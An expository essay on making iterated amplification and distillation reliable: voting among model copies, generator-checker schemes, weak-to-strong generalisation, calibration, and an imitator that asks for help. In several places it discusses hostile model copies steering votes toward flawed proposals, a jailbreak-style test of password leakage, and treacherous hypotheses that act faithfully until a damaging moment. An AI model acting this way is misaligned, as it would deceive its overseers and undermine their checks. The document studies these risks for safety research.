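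Another option is to give no answer when the models don't agree. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a way of combining several models that abstains if their likely outputs don't overlap. The method's safety guarantee holds as long as an adversary controls fewer than half of the models. The talk leaves open how to ensure that most of the models are good.

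Voting also needs copies of roughly equal ability. There is about a 3ε chance that at least one of three copies is hostile. Even if its own proposal isn't adopted, a hostile copy can do harm by swinging the vote between two good copies' proposals towards the one with the less obvious flaw. Good copies can resist this by favouring the better proposal if they are about as able as the hostile copy, but they may not see the flaw if it is much abler. In Christiano's extreme example, each copy has a small chance of being a malicious superintelligence and is otherwise a friendly human. Two such humans in discussion with one superintelligence would probably lose.

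The lottery model also leaves out questions that the trained model nearly always gets wrong. If each copy gets a question wrong 70 per cent of the time, taking the majority answer of three copies raises the error rate to 78 per cent. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, security amplification. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes the aim of security amplification as making inputs that cause bad behaviour exponentially harder to find. Treating the two problems separately keeps the mathematics simple, but it leaves unclear why a trained model would turn hostile at random rather than in response to something in the question. In practice, low average reliability may hide a set of questions on which every copy fails.

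### How much protection reward provides

Christiano argued that training by reward already has some of this protection. In an example where rewards range from 0 to 1, an overseer normally gives 0.9 to a good action and 0 to a disastrous one. If the overseer turns hostile 1 per cent of the time and then gives the disaster a 1, the disaster's average reward is 0.01, while the good action's is still at least 0.89. A model that maximises average reward will therefore always avoid the disaster, whereas one that imitates the same overseer would copy its hostile answers about 1 per cent of the time.

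The hostile overseer could change the choice only between actions whose true rewards differ by about 0.01 or less. But the argument requires the overseer's failures to be spread randomly over evaluations, since a model trained by reward would exploit a consistent failure. Real training also doesn't find the best action with perfect precision. Christiano accepted that a model trained by reward might keep some small chance of a bad decision, which amplification could raise to an unacceptable level. Voting might still be necessary in that case.

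### A million steps without an error

The largest test of step-by-step voting used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In 2025, language models that tried to solve the puzzle in one long answer usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports solving the 20-disk version without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model.

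They gave each move to a separate call. The model saw the solution strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the position after it. The system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

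At one error per thousand calls, roughly the rate the researchers saw in the model's shorter replies, a run without voting would make about 1,000 mistakes. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would reduce that to about one mistake on average, with a 35 per cent chance of none. A lead of three would give a 99.9 per cent chance of finishing without error. Even if one call in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of an error-free run.

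Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of k = 3 votes. They showed that the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s·ln s. This is true only if the steps stay small. When one call makes many moves, two samples seldom match exactly, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The system also threw away replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), since these often came from a model that had become confused. This made little difference to the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which had been well above what independent errors would produce. One step took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print for that step, the model misread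 which disk was on top of a stack and made the same illegal move, but wrote the resulting position in two different ways. Only exact matches counted as agreement, so the votes for that move were split between two candidates. The correct answer was still the most common in further samples.

Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. Each step has one correct answer and every call receives the full plan, so the copies don't have to choose among several correct answers or agree on a plan. Meyerson and colleagues say that their main experiment tests only whether the model can carry out a plan, not whether it has the insight to make one. No copy was trying to mislead the others, and no new model learned from the results.

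In a smaller experiment that more closely resembles a question tree, they had copies of GPT-4.1 mini split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, solve those and combine the results. The copies voted on both the split and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. The model could therefore find usable splits by itself, at least for arithmetic, where good splits are well known and easy to judge.

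Voting works much better on some puzzles than on others, even when the strategy is known. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, compared Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces must change places. OpenAI's o4-mini made errors on at most 8 per cent of attempts at any Hanoi step measured. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were nearly error-free, but from n = 12 onwards the model got a few steps wrong more than half the time, often by dropping one piece from a long row of identical ones. When the winning answer needed a three-vote lead, the model solved 76 per cent of Checkers Jumping puzzles at n = 11, 16 per cent at n = 12 and none at n = 13, although the puzzle at n = 13 needs only 195 moves.

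The voting formula explains the collapse. If the right answer appears in 40 per cent of samples and one wrong answer in the other 60, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right answer 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2 per cent of the time. Pushkin and Abbé raised success at n = 13 to 76 per cent by having the model plan eight moves ahead when its first answers disagreed, and by also counting votes from plans begun one move earlier. A step that the model usually got wrong from one position was often easier from the position before it.

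Christiano's copies talk to one another before they vote, whereas the calls in these experiments answered separately. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theory of error correction among agents and finds the million-step result broadly consistent with it. The theory does not cover open-ended debate, in which messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Discussion may help good copies recognise each other, but it also gives a hostile copy a chance to persuade them.

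### One generator and several checkers

When a question has many good answers, copies can judge one proposed answer instead of each writing their own. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2024) proposed a design with one generator and n checkers. The generator writes an answer, the checkers judge it separately, and the system releases it if at least k approve. Otherwise the generator tries again.

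This design can solve the problem of the 99 good answers if the checkers have some ability to tell good answers from bad. If each checker approves 90 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of bad ones, three independent checkers all approve a good answer 72.9 per cent of the time and a bad one 2.7 per cent of the time. Requiring all three approvals cuts the share of bad answers from 1 per cent to about 0.04 per cent, and the generator needs about 1.4 attempts on average to produce an accepted answer.

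*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) extends this calculation to a chain of steps. If an attempt is correct and accepted with probability a, and wrong and accepted with probability b, an accepted step is wrong with probability q = b/(a + b). A chain of n steps then fails with probability at most nq. In the example above, a chain of ten steps would fail about 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 9.6 per cent without checks. Stopping at the first rejection reduces the number of checks without changing these rates.

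In the 2026 version of their paper, Watts and Sokol report two tests with six checkers. The first used an algebra problem that GPT-4o mini could almost always solve. After a user insisted on a different answer, the model gave a wrong one in 62 of 100 trials. With checkers, 15.6 per cent of accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. In the second, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo had to keep a password secret from a user trying to trick it. Without checkers, it leaked the password in 11 of 50 trials, and adding them reduced the share of unsafe replies to 3.2 per cent.

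The second improvement is smaller than it looks. About 15 per cent of the bot's proposed replies were unsafe during the checked run, compared with 22 per cent in the earlier trials, so the checkers cut the rate nearly fivefold, not sevenfold. Watts and Sokol also say that an answer needed four approvals out of six, but their formula gives the failure rates they predicted only if three were enough. With four, the formula gives about 4 per cent for the algebra problem instead of 15.5.

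Each test used a single prompt and a mistake the researchers already knew about. The checkers also had an easier task than the generator. In the algebra test they never faced the insistent user, and in the other test they only had to look for a leaked password. Checking an answer about which of two transit designs to choose, or whether an AI system has hidden goals, could be as hard as producing it.

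Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checkers rises, as long as the output with the highest approval rate is safe. From 50 sampled replies per task, they estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost between 109 and 160 times as much as an unchecked answer. Such a small sample can't reveal a rare bad reply that checkers find more convincing than any good one. They acknowledge that nobody can rule out such a reply when there are so many possible outputs. If one exists, a stricter threshold with more checkers will filter out the good answers faster than the bad one.

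## The case that training a new model filters out errors

Voting removes random mistakes by running several copies of a model on the same question. Distillation may also remove them, without the extra copies, because X learns from many of the overseer's answers. A random mistake in one answer is unlikely to recur in the others, so there is no pattern for X to learn. If this works well enough, each new model is more reliable than the overseer it learned from, and distillation restores some of the reliability lost in amplification every round.

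### Sampling an answer or giving the most likely one

Suppose the overseer answers 84 × 19 a thousand times. It gives 1,596 in 900 cases and slips to 1,496 in the other 100. X trains on these answers with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which penalises X by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each answer in the data. If X puts probability q on 1,596 and the rest on 1,496, its average loss is

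−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when q = 0.9. Putting 99 per cent on the right answer would raise the loss to 0.47. Training therefore pushes X to match the overseer's error rate.

X's answer then depends on decoding, the rule that turns its probabilities into an answer. If X samples from them, it gives 1,496 one time in ten, as the overseer does. If it always gives its most likely answer, it gives 1,596 every time. A setting called temperature, T, allows behaviour between these two by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 1/2 the error rate falls from 10 to 1.2 per cent, and at T = 1/3 to 0.14 per cent. With two candidate answers, the error rate has the same formula as for voting until one answer leads by k votes, with k = 1/T. One call at a temperature of 1/3 is therefore as reliable as a vote that requires a lead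 of three. Longer answers complicate the comparison, because decoding usually applies the temperature to each token separately.

If an overseer in the next round relies on ten such answers from X, at least one is wrong 65 per cent of the time when X samples, about 1.4 per cent of the time at T = 1/3, and never when X gives its most likely answer. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) cites 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues that also found that temperature can help a trained model surpass the sources it learned from.

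If X always gives the answer it considers most likely, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. An overseer that is right 40 per cent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over twenty wrong answers, still teaches X that the right answer is the most likely. But if a wrong answer is the most common, X gives it every time, even though the overseer gave it only some of the time. The table shows three overseers with the same average error rate, assuming two candidate answers per question and an X that has learned the overseer's frequencies exactly.

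| Where the overseer's errors fall | X samples | X gives its most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every question, 10% of the time | 10% | 0% |
| 10% of questions, every time | 10% | 10% |
| 15% of questions, 60% of the time; the rest, 1.2% | 10% | 15% |

X will usually train on thousands of different multiplications rather than one question repeated a thousand times, and it will learn whatever rule fits most of them. A large model might also memorise individual slips, but that would not help it predict the answers to new questions, because random slips cannot be predicted from the question.

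Whether training filters out errors also depends on the labels and the loss. If the overseer passes on only its most likely answer, its random slips rarely reach X. Squared error, a common loss for numerical estimates, trains X to give the average of the overseer's answers. Estimates that are too high then cancel others that are too low, but in the multiplication example the average is 1,586, a wrong answer that the overseer never gave. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles of teacher and student in the loss. Used alone, it is lowest when X gives all its probability to the overseer's most likely answer. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found this loss less sensitive to a teacher's uncertainty than ordinary cross-entropy, and adding it consistently improved their students. Training by reward also tends to discard random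 slips, as in Christiano's example of the occasionally hostile overseer.

In the 2018 system, Christiano and colleagues trained X to predict the overseer's output one symbol at a time. X therefore learns to assign some probability to the random errors in that output, and how much those errors affect the next round depends largely on how the copies of X choose their answers.

### Failures injected into the overseer

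Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, tested the idea on the code from the 2018 experiments. Möhn wanted to know when a round of IDA raises the failure rate and when it lowers it, and therefore whether the method always needs a separate step such as voting. *Announcing the Farlamp project* proposed converting the system from learning by imitation to learning from reward, making the overseer fail on purpose, and measuring how this affected the overall failure rate. Möhn later changed the order and began by injecting failures into the existing imitation version.

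The experiments used a tiny model and easy versions of one of the 2018 tasks. In that task, the system has to reshuffle a list the same way k times and report where a given item ends up. X learned to be more reliable than its overseer.

In 2018, X was always less accurate than its overseer, the reverse of Möhn's result. The two findings are compatible because Möhn added errors that X could discard, while the program that played the human in 2018 made no mistakes of its own. The 2018 overseer therefore had fewer random errors for distillation to remove, and X's imperfect learning may have outweighed any filtering.

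Möhn presented this as an encouraging result from a project that yielded few other insights, since the remaining results either confirmed how the code behaved or were useless because of mistakes in the experiments. Möhn deliberately kept the runs short and on a local machine to make the code easier to understand and fix, but experiments this small leave open whether a large model would filter errors in the same way. The task was also favourable to filtering, because each question has exactly one right answer.

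Möhn never ran the reward-based version. Christiano had funded nine months of work between January 2019 and January 2020, and two grant-makers then rejected applications for more funding. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Möhn (2020) gives the lack of funding as the main obstacle and says the results had not been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. The project therefore provides some evidence that training by imitation filters out errors, but none that reward would make voting unnecessary.

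### Students that outperform a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a related effect in much larger models. They wanted to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people. They first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, and trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to show what it could achieve with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

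(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the copy trained on correct labels 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would also score 60 per cent, so it would recover none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

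| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training through intermediate model sizes helped, mostly for larger students |
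| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training on the text of the replies added about 10 to 20 percentage points |

The result on preferences was the weakest, but it matters most for safety because developers use predictions of people's preferences to train assistants to behave as people want.

Burns and colleagues attribute these gains largely to what the student knows before training on the weak labels. A large model that can already recognise a positive film review needs the labels mainly to identify the task. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, gives a Bayesian version of this explanation, in which the labels fit the supervisor's flawed rule better than the true rule, but the student starts out favouring the true rule. Averaging out random errors cannot explain the gains, because a small model tends to make the same mistakes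 on the same kinds of example.

EleutherAI found the same effect when a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion. The student recovered part of the gap on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. EleutherAI then had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two passes brought no consistent improvement. This second experiment is closer to distillation in IDA, where X need not be larger than the copies inside its overseer. The result suggests that a student's existing knowledge may correct some errors once without correcting more in every round.

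IDA is also meant to answer questions that no person can, so what X learned from human writing may be less help in recognising wrong labels. Burns and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own setup. The student's earlier training data probably contained questions much like the test questions, so its abilities may have been easier to bring out than those of a future model that exceeds human ability.

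### Why a student rejects some wrong labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the correction by similarities between examples. Suppose the teacher labels a negative review containing the word "incredible" as positive, but labels most paraphrases of it correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike can reproduce the mistake only by mislabeling the other paraphrases too, so it matches more of the teacher's labels by calling them all negative.

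Their bound makes this exact. Let α be the teacher's error rate on a class of examples, D the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher there, and c a measure of how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the mislabelled ones. For a student that treats all neighbouring examples alike, and under some further conditions, the student's true error is at most

D + α(1 − 1.5c)

If a teacher is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a student that corrected every mistake would disagree with it 10 per cent of the time. At that rate of disagreement, c = 0.8 limits the student's error rate to 8 per cent, so the student must have improved on its teacher. But the limit rises to 12.5 per cent if c is 0.5, and improvement is then not guaranteed.

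Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude teacher that compared how often "incredible" and "horrible" appeared. On negative reviews the teacher was wrong 11 per cent of the time, and the student was wrong 4 per cent of the time in the worst of five training runs. On positive reviews the teacher was wrong 33 per cent of the time, and the student's worst result was 35 per cent. The measured value of c was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones. The same student therefore corrected its teacher on negative reviews but failed to on positive ones, which an average over both classes would have hidden.

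Another group of theories considers which errors the student can represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, with squared error as the loss. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the teacher's error that it can represent and none of the rest, then adds whatever error it would have made with perfect labels. A more accurate teacher therefore does not necessarily produce a better student. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

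The gain can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds conditions in which, for simple two-layer networks, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. A tenfold cut in the teacher's error would then cut the student's about a hundredfold, and the error of a vote among three copies scales in much the same way. The result matches a known limit on how much a student can gain with this kind of network. With more complicated targets or a different stopping time, the gain may be smaller or vanish.

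Most of these theories give the student an advantage over the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) and stopping training early. It also examines a student with none of these advantages. This student has the same capacity as the teacher and trains to convergence by the same rule, on fresh inputs labelled by the teacher. This case is especially relevant to IDA, which may use the same design of X in every round.

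### Errors that follow a pattern

The theories also imply that filtering fails when H′ makes the same error consistently. If H′ drops a carry, as in the earlier example, every sum that needs it gets a wrong label. The faulty rule then fits the training data perfectly, so an X with enough capacity will learn it, and giving the most likely answer will not help. Similarly, a student that only counts words would have reproduced the film-review teacher exactly, because it could have put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

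Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, ordinary training on weak labels should teach the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. They saw signs of this in practice. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students copied some of the supervisors' mistakes.

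*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes the same sequence mathematically for a small image-recognition network. With plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the improvement. Stopping at the right moment would help, but finding that moment requires correct labels. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap when they chose the stopping point with correct labels than with weak ones.

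However, a larger student does not always copy more of its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. Wu and Sahai prove that a student trained on enough labels from a teacher barely better than chance can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still classify new examples almost perfectly. Their student succeeds because its features already emphasise the property that determines the right answer. With too few labels, it guesses at random.

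How easy an error is to copy therefore matters as much as the size of the student. Human errors may be especially easy to copy. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will have learned from human writing to predict what people think, whereas the students in their experiments had no such practice at predicting small models. In IDA, the overseer's habits come from a person through H′, and an X built on a modern language model would probably have been trained on text that shows similar habits.

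Filtering can also make the next round harder. An X that always gives its most likely answer will make the same mistake every time it is asked the same question. The next overseer then passes on that mistake consistently, so the next X has no random variation to average away. Repeated filtering can therefore remove only mistakes that are new in each round, such as occasional slips by the human.

Li and Cai prove that developers cannot in general detect from unlabelled data alone when filtering fails. They construct two cases with the same inputs, teachers and students but different true answers. Training on the first teacher's labels lowers the squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 in one case and raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the other. No method can tell the two cases apart without some correct labels. A modest number may be enough, because the number needed depends on which questions about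 the teachers remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. But even a few may be hard to obtain for tasks beyond human scale.

### Wrong steps and wrong answers

An overseer's answer can be wrong because of one slip or because the whole approach was mistaken. He, Yin and Peng (2024) found in *Guiding Through Complexity* that this difference greatly affects how well the student learns. They trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, on worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of the correct solutions with ones that reached a wrong final answer. Accuracy on five sets of test problems did not fall steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, and on the MATH benchmark the best and worst results differed by only 4.6 per cent.

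The share of wrong steps had a much larger effect. He and colleagues count a step as wrong if it is illogical or irrelevant to the steps before it, but not if it correctly uses a number that was already wrong. When the share of wrong final answers was the same, differences in the share of wrong steps led to accuracy gaps of up to 30 per cent on MATH. In one comparison, about 90 per cent of the solutions from each of two models ended in a wrong answer, and the student that learned from the model with more wrong steps scored 12 per cent lower.

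The earlier argument about the most likely answer helps explain this. The hard solutions averaged about 13 steps. If steps fail independently and a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong, an error rate of only 16 per cent per step makes 90 per cent of final answers wrong. At each step, 84 per cent of the student's training examples are still correct, so it can learn a good method from solutions that mostly fail. The main experiment favoured this outcome, because its wrong solutions to hard problems came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the student.

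He and colleagues also compared training on full problems with training on their easier parts. On several tests, the student improved more from full problems with 90 per cent of the solutions wrong than from the parts alone with every solution correct. Training on both worked better still, and the best results on MATH came when 50 per cent of the answers to full problems and 10 per cent of the answers to the parts were wrong. This favours training X on a wide range of questions, including hard ones that its overseer often gets wrong.

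In IDA, H′ learns from individual decisions, so it can benefit from a transcript that contains one bad step among several good ones. X trains only on the question and the final answer, so one bad step can ruin its training example. This is a reason to keep each round short. If every decision fails at random 5 per cent of the time and any failure spoils the answer, an overseer that makes six decisions is right about 74 per cent of the time, and X can learn the right answer because it is the most common one. With thirty decisions, the overseer is right only 21 per cent of the time, and X will learn the right answer only if no single wrong answer is more common.

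## The case for a model that asks when it is unsure

The overseer that makes thirty decisions is right only 21 per cent of the time. If it reports that figure, it does limited harm, because few people would rely on its answer. If it assumes that each decision is 99 per cent reliable, it reports 74 per cent instead, and people may act on an answer that is usually wrong.

Voting and filtering aim to make answers right more often. Another approach is to track how likely each answer is to be wrong. A calibrated model of the human becomes less confident as a question tree gets deeper, so the system can get help from the real human before it becomes too uncertain to be useful. An overconfident model would instead build up errors that nobody notices.

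### Ten answers that all have to be right

Suppose a final answer depends on ten independent sub-answers all being correct, and each is correct 95 per cent of the time. The final answer is then correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A calibrated system assigns 95 per cent confidence to each sub-answer and reports 60 per cent for the final answer, while a system that assigns 99 per cent to each reports 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

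| Sub-answers needed | How often the final answer is right | Calibrated system reports | Overconfident system reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 21% | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 37% |

If developers let each system answer only when it is at least 80 per cent confident, the calibrated one will decline the ten-part question or ask for help, while the overconfident one will answer and be wrong four times in ten. Neither will answer the hundred-part question, but the overconfident system's reported confidence of 37 per cent can still mislead people. A security team might spend a week on a lead with a 37 per cent chance of being right, but would ignore one with a 0.6 per cent chance.

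Two rounds of IDA are enough to get from the first row of the table to the last. After one round, X gives the ten-part answer in a single call, with 90 per cent confidence. If the next overseer combines ten such answers, it reports 37 per cent confidence but is right only 0.6 per cent of the time. The reported confidence is 1.5 times the true chance of being right after the first round, and about 60 times after the second.

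Multiplying the probabilities works only if the sub-answers fail independently. If they share errors, the system's confidence in the final answer can be wrong even when its confidence in each sub-answer is calibrated.

### What asking costs

The calibrated system gets the hundred-part question wrong just as often as the overconfident one, and its reported confidence of 0.6 per cent is accurate but useless. If it may answer only when it is at least 80 per cent confident, it can combine no more than four sub-answers that are each 95 per cent reliable. X would never learn to answer harder questions, so the loop would stop making it more capable.

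To get further, the system has to hand some steps to a person. This takes little of the person's time when the doubt is concentrated in a few steps. Suppose nine of the ten sub-answers are each right 99.5 per cent of the time and the tenth only 55 per cent of the time. The final answer is then right 53 per cent of the time, or 96 per cent if a person reliably supplies the tenth sub-answer. But if all ten are each right 95 per cent of the time, the person has to supply nine of them for the final answer to be right 95 per cent of the time.

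Even if H′ rarely defers to people, it can use a lot of their time. With ten million training examples, H′ makes about 100 million decisions. If it hands over 1 per cent of them and each takes a minute, they would take one person more than eight working years. To stay within the 24,000 human decisions used for the most demanding task in 2018, H′ could hand over only about one decision in 4,000.

The person the model asks may not know the answer either. In IDA, the person receives only one step, which they may be able to answer even when the whole question is too hard for them. But if the step is a judgement that experts disagree on, asking a person may replace the model's uncertainty with an unreliable answer.

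### An imitator that acts where its hypotheses agree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) worked out a precise rule for when an imitator should ask for help. The imitator and a human demonstrator share one long sequence of decisions, and nothing resets after a mistake. At each step, the imitator either acts or asks the demonstrator to act. In IDA, the demonstrator would be H and the imitator H′.

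The rule has five parts:

1. The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each gives a probability for every action in every situation, and each has a starting weight.
2. When the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave that action a high probability. The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged.
3. The imitator ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps a plausible set. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
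4. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The imitator acts according to them and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator.

In the network example, suppose three plausible hypotheses predict which part of the problem H will ask about first.

| | Servers | Routers | How the two interact |
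|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Hypothesis B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Hypothesis C | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lowest | 50% | 30% | 0% |

H′ asks about the servers with probability 50 per cent, asks about the routers with probability 30 per cent, and hands the decision to H with probability 20 per cent. It never chooses the interaction by itself, because two of the hypotheses rule that out.

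The imitator, H′, asks for help only when plausible hypotheses disagree. If they all predict that H will choose between servers and routers at random, H′ also chooses at random, without asking. A smaller α lets more hypotheses into the plausible set, so H′ is more cautious and asks for help more often.

### Why the questions have to become rare

As long as the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, the imitator acting alone never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator can also choose that action when asked. So if the imitator asks with probability θ, the action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator chose every action.

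These factors multiply over a run. If θ is never above 1 per cent in 100 steps, any sequence of events is at most about 2.7 (1.01¹⁰⁰) times as likely as under the demonstrator. A disaster that the demonstrator would cause in one run in a million would happen in at most 2.7 runs in a million. If θ stayed at 20 per cent, the factor could exceed 80 million, which is too large to give a useful limit.

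Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions do become rare. If |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the starting weight of the true hypothesis, the expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The imitator can keep asking forever even if the sum of cubes is finite, but it must ask less and less often. For example, if θ fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps. By the end of those steps, it would be asking about once every thousand steps.

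Their other main result is about safety. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability with the imitator acting is also limited, and this limit falls towards zero as the event's probability with the demonstrator does. This holds while the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set, which it does for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a hundredth of w therefore makes that probability at least 99 per cent.

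The safety limit is extremely loose. One example is a run of 1,000 steps with two possible actions, a starting weight of one half on the truth and α set to a hundredth of that weight. The formula then gives a limit below 100 per cent only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than 42,000 zeros after the decimal point. The theorem shows that safe imitation without resets is possible in principle, but it gives no usable estimate of the risk in a real system.

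The imitator did much better in a small simulation than the formulas require. It stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, deciding on features such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. Each client wanted a particular mix and left if the recommendations clearly departed from it. The imitator began with about half a million hypotheses. At one point the best-supported hypothesis gave one recommendation a probability of 22 per cent, while others in the plausible set gave it between 11 and 44 per cent, so the imitator used the lowest figure, 11 per cent.

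Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the model asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Most steps required no recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4 per cent of the recommendations. With equal starting weights, the theorem's upper bound on the sum would have been about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. Including the true travel agent among the hypotheses also made the simulation easier.

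### What the guarantees assume

The proofs' most important assumption is that the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this will often be unrealistic, because any computer model of a person will differ from the person. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough, but leave that for later work. If every hypothesis wrongly predicts that H will forget to ask how the servers and routers interact, they agree, so the imitator makes the mistake without asking.

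Developers also have to set α well below the starting weight of the truth, which they do not know. The paper offers no general way to estimate that weight.

The safety result assumes that the demonstrator and the environment respond the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. A real person may remember the steps they took but have forgotten, or never seen, the ones the model took. Giving the model a record of who acted when would help it predict the effect on the person's behavior, but the person would still behave differently from someone who had done all the work. IDA reduces the problem by keeping each step small and self-contained.

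Finally, the theorem protects only against events that the demonstrator makes unlikely, so it does nothing about the human's own habitual mistakes.

The guarantee suits H′ better than it suits X. H′ always imitates the same person, although the sub-answers that person reads change from round to round. X imitates the whole overseer, which becomes more complex every round, so the true overseer may eventually be too complex to appear among the hypotheses. Guarantees for successive rounds could probably be combined, but the permitted risk would grow with each round. Developers could compensate with a smaller α, but the model would then ask more questions.

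### How many questions, and how much computation

Cohen described the method in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post that led to a long discussion of how many questions the method requires. Christiano began with a case in which the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Imagine 1,000 hypotheses, one of them true, and 1,000 decisions. On each decision, a different hypothesis disagrees with the other 999. Usually the dissenter is wrong, but on one decision it is the true hypothesis, and following the other 999 would lead to disaster. The imitator can't identify that decision in advance, so it has to keep asking until the decision arrives, which may be at the end.

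The errors of ordinary Bayesian prediction grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the starting weight of the correct hypothesis. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, it needs about ten halvings, while a model that asks may need up to 1,000 questions. Christiano thought the starting weight of a correct model of a person was probably below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion, so a method that needs questions in proportion to 1/w would be hopeless.

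Cohen replied that such a case is unlikely at the start. Most hypotheses about a person make wrong predictions immediately, so each early answer should eliminate a large share of them. The difficult ones are treacherous hypotheses, which predict the person perfectly until a moment when a false prediction would do the most damage. The number of questions would then depend on how much weight these have compared with the true hypothesis. Cohen expected this ratio to be manageable, since a treacherous hypothesis has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, which should make it more complicated and so give it less weight.

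Christiano was less confident, because a short program that works out how to predict people may be simpler than a direct description of a person, and that program could be treacherous. If the honest model took 100 more bits to describe, treacherous models could outweigh it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

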